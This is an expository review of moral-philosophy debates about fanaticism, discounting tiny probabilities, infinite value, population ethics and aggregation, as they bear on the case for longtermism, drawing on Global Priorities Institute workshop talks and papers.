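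Thinking that fanaticism is probably false may not be enough to avoid fanatical preferences. Some philosophers hold that we should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and maximise expected utility across the moral theories we find credible. Anyone who does this and gives a fanatical theory any credence ends up with fanatical preferences, because a small fraction of an unlimited value is still unlimited. This could equally be a reason to reject this approach to moral uncertainty.

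### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that we should accept gambles with a tiny chance of vast value. In his main example, you can spend $2,000 on bednets and be certain to prevent one death, or spend it on speculative physics research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. He thinks the research is better, however tiny the chance.

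Most people's intuitions are firmly against his view, but he doubts that intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings are good reasons to distrust our reactions to tiny probabilities, though they don't show that the fanatic's reaction is right.

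Wilkinson's main argument adapts an old objection to the view that we should raise average welfare. The objection is that, on this view, whether it is good to have a child depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Opponents of fanaticism who hold that value has an upper limit face the same objection, because the more value the past contained, the less the future can add.

They could reply that adding the same known amount of value to every outcome never changes which option is better. But Wilkinson shows that the problem remains if they don't know the amount. He relies on stochastic dominance, a principle very few decision theorists reject. It implies that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some.

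Suppose you can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a vast number, and you are too cautious to prefer the gamble, however vast the number. Whichever you choose, the total value also includes the value of everything that happened in ancient Egypt, which you can't affect and know little about. Suppose this value, measured in lives, has a one-in-10,000 chance of falling in any given one-life interval near the middle of its range, and a smaller chance elsewhere.

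Saving one life takes the world past a total in the middle of the range only if Egypt's total leaves the world less than one life short, which has a probability of one in 10,000. The gamble takes the world past the same total if the world is short by almost any amount and the gamble succeeds, which has a probability of about one in 2,000. If extreme values of Egypt's total are also likely enough, the gamble gives a better chance of passing every total, so stochastic dominance now requires you to prefer it. Your choice therefore depends on how much you know about ancient Egypt.

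Wilkinson then replaces Egypt with the Indus Valley civilisation, about which archaeologists still have plenty to learn. You could know in advance that years of studying it would make you stop preferring the gamble, whatever you found, yet you have to prefer the gamble until you do the research. He finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

Russell argues that the general principles behind such arguments for fanaticism are inconsistent with it. One of these principles is separability, the principle that adding the same far-off lives to two options never changes which is better. Beckstead and Thomas rely on something like it when they object that timid choices depend on what happens in distant galaxies.

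Russell's counterexample starts with a lottery in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, creating 2 happy lives if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. He compares it with two reduced lotteries with the same probabilities that always create one fewer life. The full lottery is clearly better than either. By separability, two copies of the full lottery, one here and one in a distant galaxy, must be better than the two reduced lotteries together.

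But Russell connects the reduced lotteries with an extra coin toss. On heads, the first creates one life and the second creates one fewer than twice as many as the full lottery. On tails, they swap roles. Each still has the right probabilities, and together they always create as many lives as the two copies of the full lottery. So one pair of lotteries would have to be better than another pair that has the same result in every case.

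Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. Restricted versions of the principles do support it when combined with stronger assumptions elsewhere, and he finds every consistent view very strange. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023), Wilkinson replies that the premises of the Egypt argument survive these objections. Still, Russell's criticism weakens the Indus Valley argument considerably. A fanatic with two St Petersburg gambles also knows in advance that she will want to swap, whatever she learns. Wilkinson can't dismiss such gambles as too exotic, because his own argument needs uncertainty with no upper or lower limit.

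### Ignoring small probabilities

Jacob Barrett argued against fanaticism at the twelfth workshop, in June 2023. His abstract for "In Defense of Moderation" in the Global Priorities Institute's programme proposes discounting tiny probabilities of enormous value, with a vague boundary between the probabilities we should discount and those we shouldn't.

The simplest form of discounting, which ignores every outcome below some probability, fails because ten more happy years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable. Ignoring them all would mean ignoring the ten years altogether. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring only the best and worst extremes of each option, except to break ties.

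A sharp cutoff still gives absurd results. If the cutoff is one in 100,000, a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. Yet a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize is still better than any sure good. Barrett's vague boundary makes the cutoff less arbitrary, since nobody has to name its exact probability. But he still has to refuse some of the devil's trades, even if he can't say which to refuse first.

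Petra Kosonen argued in December 2021 that discounting tiny probabilities does not defeat longtermism. Her talk, "Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future", appears in the programme for the Global Priorities Institute's *8th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2021). According to a summary of her paper, such discounting does protect us from Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return.

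Greaves and MacAskill's figures suggest that she may be right, at least about AI. On their assumptions, spending $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, so someone who ignored chances below one in a million would still count it. That person would have to ignore their one-in-a-billion credence in settling the Solar System, but AI work does better than bednets even without that possibility.

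Discounting tiny probabilities is more damaging if each donor applies it to her own gift. A donation of $100 has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, so she would ignore that chance and not give. If ten million donors reasoned like this, their combined $1 billion would not be spent, even though they all agreed that spending it was worthwhile. This seems a good reason to apply the probability cutoff to what donors achieve together, but that requires a way to decide which donors count as acting together.

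### Expected value, to a point

Tarsney takes a middle position in "Expected Value, to a Point" (*Noûs*, 2025), using the same arithmetic as the Egypt argument. We are deeply uncertain how much value the rest of the universe contains, and given this background uncertainty, stochastic dominance alone requires us to take many gambles with higher expected value.

The requirement no longer applies when the probability is small enough. In the Egypt example, if the gamble's chance of success falls below about one in 5,000, saving one life becomes more likely than the gamble to take the world past a total in the middle of the range. Neither option then dominates, and we may choose either. So Tarsney can require ordinary risk-taking without requiring fanaticism.

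How far the requirement extends depends on how uncertain we are. According to Wilkinson, who discusses an earlier version of the argument, Tarsney bases his estimate on our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets. He concludes that the requirement covers many gambles with chances as low as one in a billion, and probably much lower.

Unlike a cutoff, this test gives the same answer for $100 as for $1 billion. For the kind of distribution Wilkinson uses, the spread of our uncertainty must be at least the sure benefit divided by the gamble's chance of success. A larger donation increases the benefit and the chance in proportion, so the ratio stays the same. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, we must prefer AI work to bednets once the spread reaches about 25 billion lives' worth of value. For asteroid detection, the spread must be more than three million times as wide. Uncertainty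 about other inhabited planets could plausibly produce the first spread, and perhaps the second.

Anyone who uses the permission to refuse the remaining long shots still faces the Indus Valley objection, because learning more about the universe could predictably change their choices.

### Caution about one's own impact

Greaves and MacAskill expect risk aversion to favour longtermism. Lara Buchak argued at the sixth workshop that we should avoid risk when choosing for others, unless we know their attitudes to it. But many donors worry about a different risk, that their own money will achieve nothing. This worry favours bednets, because a single gift to prevent extinction will almost certainly make no difference.

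Greaves criticised this way of thinking in a 2022 talk, "On the desire to make a difference". In the extract published by the Global Priorities Institute, she says that thinking of benevolence as making a difference is fine only if one is extremely careful about how one does it. She and her co-authors argue that caution about one's own impact can leave everyone worse off.

Suppose that 10,000 donors each support a different village of 200 people, all of whom will otherwise die. A donor can save one villager, chosen by lot, or pay for a project with a 1% chance of saving the whole village. If all the donors play safe, they save 10,000 people. If they all take the risk and the projects succeed or fail independently, they will save about 20,000 and almost certainly more than 10,000. Playing safe guarantees that each donor saves someone, but it halves each villager's chance of survival, from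 1% to 0.5%.

This is a strong objection to caution about one's own impact, but not to caution about how the world turns out. If all the projects depended on the same untested drug, there would be a 99% chance of saving nobody, and a donor who cared only about the villagers might reasonably choose a safer option. Beckstead and Thomas note that the objections of Greaves and her co-authors apply to all timid views that evaluate only the difference one makes. Hayley Clatterbuck discussed the same attitude in a December 2023 talk, "Difference making risk aversion". Anyone who defends this attitude has to explain why it should matter who does the good, and not just how much good gets done.

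### Infinite value

The universe may well be infinite and contain infinite value, in which case any finite good we do leaves the total unchanged. Loren Fryxell pointed out at the sixth workshop that even a small probability of this makes the expected total infinite or undefined for every act, so we should apparently be indifferent between them all. In the programme for the Global Priorities Institute's *2nd Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2019), Tarsney says that we can very probably affect only a finite part of the universe, at least predictably, and that many theories let us compare our options by looking at that part alone. Wilkinson was more pessimistic at the same workshop. Physical chaos means that small acts have unpredictable effects on everything that follows, and if the future is infinite, he argued, our existing methods imply that no outcome is better than any other.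 We would then have no justification for longtermism, or for judging any act better than another, unless we abandoned "some dearly held moral principles". Russell opened the Global Priorities Institute's *13th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2023) with a talk called "Infinite Futility", and Tarsney and Wilkinson wrote a chapter on the subject together, published in 2025. Tarsney's approach works only if the effects we can't predict cancel out or don't count, which Wilkinson argues we can't assume in an infinite, chaotic universe.

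## How possible people and small benefits count

Even in a finite universe, how bad human extinction would be depends on whether it is good to create happy people. Extinction this century would kill about eight billion people and prevent far more from ever existing. Nearly all the value in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation comes from those possible future people.

### Adding people to the world

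Philosophers usually measure welfare on a scale where zero represents a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, while the average view divides that sum by the number of people. On a critical-level view, adding a person improves the world only if their welfare exceeds a fixed level.

Suppose ten people have welfare 8 and we can add ten more at 3. The total rises from 80 to 110, so the total view favours adding them. The average falls from 8 to 5.5, so the average view opposes it. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed level from each new person's welfare. If the level is 4, the new people count for minus 10 and the view opposes adding them, but if it is 2, they count for plus 10 and the view favours it.

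These views therefore disagree about extinction. If the future would contain 10²⁰ good lives, extinction is an enormous loss on the total view. On a critical-level view, it is an enormous loss if those lives are above the critical level and an enormous gain if they are below it. On the average view, the value of extinction depends mainly on whether future people would be happier on average than everyone else, and their number seems to matter much less.

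The total view implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: however good the lives in one population are, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better. Subtracting a positive critical level from each person's welfare avoids this, but it can rank adding miserable people above adding a larger number of mildly happy people. If the level is 2, adding 100 people at welfare 1 counts as minus 100, while adding ten people at minus 5 counts as only minus 70.

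The Asymmetry holds that we ought not to create bad lives but have no duty to create good ones. The usual argument for it is that a person with a bad life can complain that we created her, whereas nobody can complain of never having existed. If that is right, the main reason to prevent extinction is the eight billion deaths. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 spent on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one in a trillion. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the $100 saves 0.008 lives in expectation, about a third of what it would save if spent on bednets. AI safety work therefore remains a respectable cause for someone who counts only those deaths, but it loses its astronomical advantage.

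### The Asymmetry under uncertainty

Teru Thomas spoke about the Asymmetry at the first workshop, in March 2019. He wrote in his abstract that hardly anyone had worked it out as a full theory, so it was difficult to say what it implies about extinction. Thomas (2019) tries to develop such a theory in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*. *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* published the article in 2023, but the details here come from the working paper.

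According to the best-known theory of the Asymmetry, we should minimise harm. You harm someone if they could have been better off, and non-existence counts as zero, so creating a bad life is a harm and failing to create a good one isn't. This theory has very implausible implications when we are uncertain how lives will go. Suppose a child will almost certainly have welfare 100 but has a tiny chance of welfare minus 1. Creating her involves some expected harm and not creating her involves none, so anyone who minimises expected harm must not create her. By the same reasoning, we should prefer extinction, since any long future will include some bad lives.

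Thomas avoids this by borrowing the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require us to act and reasons that only justify acting. Thomas suggests that good lives can justify creating some bad ones alongside them, but never require us to create anybody.

He leaves two questions open, and they give him four versions of the theory:

- Can the creation of good lives also justify a cost to people who exist anyway? "Soft" versions say yes and "hard" versions say no.
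- If we can create either a happy person or a different, less happy one, must we choose the happier? "Wide" versions say yes and "narrow" versions say no. This matters because most acts that affect the distant future also change who will live in it.

Thomas extends these theories to uncertain choices using three principles. The first is that only each person's own prospects matter, so if two options give each person the same chances of the same results, we should treat the options alike. The second is that, within any possible outcome, it makes no difference which person gets which result. The third is that multiplying everyone into identical copies changes nothing. He proves that, given these principles, a theory's implications for choices with known outcomes determine its implications for uncertain choices.

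He then applies all four versions to a simplified choice. Humanity will probably have a great future, but there is a small chance of extinction and an equal chance of a drab future, in which a huge population has lives that are, on average, barely worth living. We can do nothing, or we can replace either the extinction or the drab future with a great one. Either replacement would require the same sacrifice from present people.

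Suppose preventing extinction and preventing the drab future each cost 1 unit. Preventing extinction adds good lives worth 100 units in expectation, while preventing the drab future removes bad lives worth minus 5 and adds good lives worth 95. On the narrow, soft version, the 100 units cancel the cost of preventing extinction but can't outweigh it, so we may prevent extinction or do nothing. But removing the bad lives in the drab future is worth 5 and costs 1, which leaves a reason of strength 4 that requires us to prevent that future.

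With all three options available, every version forbids doing nothing. Both soft versions allow either intervention, and both hard versions require us to prevent the drab future. None requires us to prevent extinction, and Thomas thinks it would be difficult to change the example to get that result. He assumes that the bad lives in the drab future outweigh the cost to present people. That is plausible if the population is vast, because even a small proportion of bad lives could outnumber everyone alive today. In a recorded talk from September 2019, Thomas concluded that many views support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives, even at some sacrifice to ourselves.

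So the Asymmetry affects what longtermists should work on more than whether people should be longtermists. It removes most of the case for asteroid detection, which matters mainly because it helps prevent human extinction, but not the case for preventing a future full of misery.

The theory's main drawback is that "ought to choose" is not transitive. Suppose Adam exists at welfare 100. We ought to choose Adam and two new people all at 105 over this, since it benefits him and the newcomers have good lives. We ought to choose Adam at 95 and the other two at 125 over that, because the three are better off on average. Yet we may then go back to Adam alone at 100, since that benefits him and we had no duty to create the others. Thomas handles such cycles with a method borrowed from vote counting, which compares the strength of the reasons along each chain of options. This rules out pointless sacrifices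 when all the options are available at once. He does not address options that arrive one after another, which is how the devil exploited people without transitive preferences.

The programme for the Global Priorities Institute's *10th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2022) lists another talk by Thomas on uncertainty, *The Multiverse and the Veil*. He asks whether someone who accepts the total view can avoid fanaticism by being cautious about risk. He argues that they can't if they accept the first two principles, which let us treat equally likely outcomes as if they happened in separate branches of a multiverse. A one-in-a-billion chance of 10²⁰ happy lives becomes 10²⁰ happy lives in one branch out of a billion. The total across the branches is the expected total multiplied by the number of branches, so anyone who maximises total welfare must also maximise its expected value.

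Equivalently, we can choose from behind a veil of ignorance, as if for one person who might turn out to be anybody. The argument covers only reasons based on what is good for individuals, so it leaves out equality and rights, and it fails for infinite populations. Within those limits, it shows that people who accept the total view can avoid fanaticism only by rejecting one of two quite plausible principles.

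### What the public thinks

People who accept the Asymmetry often treat it as common sense. At the sixth workshop, the psychologist Lucius Caviola presented eight studies that tested such intuitions in 4,374 participants. According to the Global Priorities Institute's programme, participants judged it good to bring someone into existence if that person would be happy, and bad if they would be unhappy. They gave more weight to suffering than to happiness, and they cared about both average and total happiness. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, their preferences moved towards the total view.

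This survey finding is good evidence that laypeople don't regard creating happy people as neutral. But it doesn't refute the Asymmetry, because someone can think it good to have a happy child and still deny that anyone has a duty to have one. A survey also can't show which view is correct.

### Averages in a crowded universe

The average view seems to avoid longtermism. Suppose ten billion people have welfare 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or add any number of new people at 1.5. However many we add, the average stays below 1.5, so on the average view it is always better to help the existing people.

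Tarsney presented a reply at the third workshop, in December 2019. Tarsney and Thomas (*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, 2020) point out that the average must include everyone who ever lives, and that most of them are people and animals our choices don't affect. They prove that if this background population is large enough, the average view ranks our options the same way as a critical-level view whose critical level is the background population's average welfare.

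Suppose we can create either 1,000 people at welfare 6 or 100 people at welfare 10. If nobody else exists, creating the 100 is better on the average view, because their average welfare is higher. Now suppose a trillion people already exist at welfare 5. The 1,000 would each be 1 unit above the existing average, for a total surplus of 1,000, while the 100 would each be 5 units above it, for a total of 500. Either surplus is spread over about a trillion people, so creating the 1,000 raises the average by about one billionth and creating the 100 raises it by about half as much. Creating the 1,000 is now better on the average view. According to Tarsney and Thomas's formula, the ranking reverses whenever more than 800 people already exist at welfare 5.

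The average view's dependence on the ancient Egyptians, usually an objection to it, here works in longtermism's favour, because the dead are so numerous.

The size of the background population depends on who counts. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. If all mammals count, and 100 billion of them have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out, each living ten years on average, the total is about 6.6 × 10¹⁷. Counting all vertebrates raises it to about 5 × 10²⁰. Most of these animals lived short lives, so their average welfare is probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative. In that case the average view behaves much like the total view. But if the background population consists mostly of advanced alien civilisations, Tarsney and Thomas admit that its average welfare could be very high or very low. If it were very high, adding billions of happy humans would make the world worse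 on the average view.

In the abstract of his talk, Tarsney asserted that the background is large enough for the result to hold in practice, but the 2020 paper claims only a *prima facie* case. The caution is justified because the background has to be large compared with the population we might add, and longtermists hope to add a great many people. Suppose 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals averaged zero and humanity's survival would add 10²⁴ people at welfare 1. The average would rise to almost 1, and adding ten times as many people would barely change it. On the average view, survival would then be about 80 million times as good as giving everyone alive today one more unit of welfare. On the total view, it would be over 100 trillion times as good. The average view therefore makes survival extremely important, but less so than the total view, and the case for working to secure it weakens sooner as the probability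 of success falls.

A defender of the average view could reply that we should ignore everyone our acts can't affect and average only over the future. Tarsney and Thomas answer that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better, and that it sets people with the same values against each other. In their example, Alice must first create either a person with welfare 0, who will die before Bob chooses, or a person with welfare minus 1, who will still be alive then. Bob must then create either three people at 5 or one at 6. If Alice creates the person at 0, Bob ignores that person and creates the one at 6, which gives Alice an average of 3. If she creates the person at minus 1, Bob gets a higher average by creating the three people at 5, which gives Alice 3.5. So she creates the worse life to influence Bob, although both would prefer the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

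Others might give animals less weight than humans. Tarsney and Thomas weight mammals by lifespan and by the number of neurons in the cortex, treating them all as mice. This still leaves the equivalent of 2.3 × 10¹³ humans, nearly 3,000 times the present population. That would be enough to reverse a choice between small groups, but it would further reduce the importance of a future with 10²⁴ people.

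### High stakes and duty

Even if preventing extinction is the best thing we can do, it may not be a duty, since most people think that morality also includes rights, promises and some freedom to live one's own life. Greaves and MacAskill still argue that deontic strong longtermism is true. Christopher Cowie and Arabella Lawler summarise this argument in the programme for the Global Priorities Institute's eighth workshop, in December 2021: if the stakes are high enough and all else is equal, outcomes should guide non-consequentialists too.

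Charitable giving easily meets the condition that all else is equal. A donor who funds asteroid detection breaks no promise, violates nobody's rights, and spends no more than she would on bednets. Most non-consequentialists also accept that, to save a city, you may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch.

But a duty of this kind would displace other duties. At the third workshop, Mogensen argued that philosophers misunderstand how demanding utilitarianism is when they make the usual objection that it requires us to give most of our money to the poor. According to his abstract, it seems instead to rule out any obligation to help people who are badly off now, in favour of improving the long-term future.

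Cowie and Lawler reply that high stakes obligate us only if they are high for some individual. Non-consequentialists such as Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon deny that very small benefits to a very large number of people can outweigh a great loss to one. Most of us wouldn't let a person die to cure any number of mild headaches. Cowie and Lawler argue that longtermism depends on such outcomes, in which each of an enormous number of people gets a small expected benefit. Saving a city is different, because each inhabitant stands to lose her life.

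### A billion tiny claims

Suppose we can either spare each of a billion future people a one-in-a-million risk of death or save one present person who will otherwise certainly die. The first option prevents 1,000 deaths in expectation. But each future person bears only a tiny extra risk if we choose the second, whereas the present person dies if we choose the first. If we compare people's claims one by one without adding them up, we should save the present person.

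One could object that this assesses the claims too early. If the billion risks are independent, about 1,000 people will almost certainly die, and each of them will lose as much as the present person. It is odd to let them die because we don't know who they are.

Emma Curran objects to longtermism in her abstract for the sixth workshop. She argues that it is difficult to prefer long-term projects without aggregation (adding up benefits to different people), whether we judge by people's prospects beforehand or by how things turn out. She adds that preferring these projects requires the forms of aggregation that critics consider most suspect. She published the argument in 2025.

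Looking at the results may not help when the risk is extinction. Suppose the billion people face a single one-in-a-million chance of all dying together. Removing it still prevents 1,000 deaths in expectation, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Instead of a practical guarantee that a thousand people have full-strength claims, there is a remote chance that a billion people do, and if we discount each claim by its improbability, it is as small as before. And if extinction would prevent these people from being born, defenders of the Asymmetry will deny that they have any claim.

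The example exaggerates the contrast with ordinary charity, because bednets also reduce many people's risks a little. If $100 protects 40 people and saves 0.025 lives, each person's risk falls by one in 1,600. That reduction is still hundreds of millions of times the one in a trillion that $100 buys on Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI. So an opponent of aggregation can reasonably treat the two differently, but she has to explain how small a claim must be before it stops counting.

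Tomi Francis defended longtermism in June 2023 with what he calls the scale argument. In his abstract for the Global Priorities Institute, he first considers which outcomes are better, and for this he needs only the very weak premise that preventing a small chance that many future people suffer is better than preventing a small chance that one present person loses a trivial amount of welfare. He argues that longtermism follows if we can affect enough future people.

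The case for duty is harder to make, he says, because we can't assume that "ought to choose" is transitive. He offers two principles in place of transitivity. One concerns replication: if we should protect *n* future people from a harm rather than one present person, we should protect a thousand times *n* future people rather than a thousand present people. This is hard to deny, but it can't settle the case of the billion, where one person bears the whole loss on one side.

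His other principle, agglomeration, might. Under this principle, if we should perform each act in a series, whether or not we have performed the others, then we should perform a single act with the same results as the whole series. Suppose a fund contains exactly enough to save the present person. Taking a millionth of it lowers her chance of survival by one in a million and spares 1,000 future people a risk of the same size. It seems we should take the money, since a thousand people each have a claim as strong as hers. But if we do this a million times, for a different thousand people each time, we spare a billion people a one-in-a-million risk and she dies. Agglomeration then implies that we should also take the whole fund at once, with the same results.

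Francis returned to the subject at the fourteenth workshop, in June 2024, with a talk that the Global Priorities Institute lists as "Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms". Opponents of aggregation could respond to the fund example by denying that each withdrawal is right regardless of the others, on the grounds that what we owe the present person depends on how much we have already taken from her. That seems reasonable when each withdrawal takes a millionth of her life. But they then have to refuse some withdrawal that takes no more from her than the previous one and helps just as many people.
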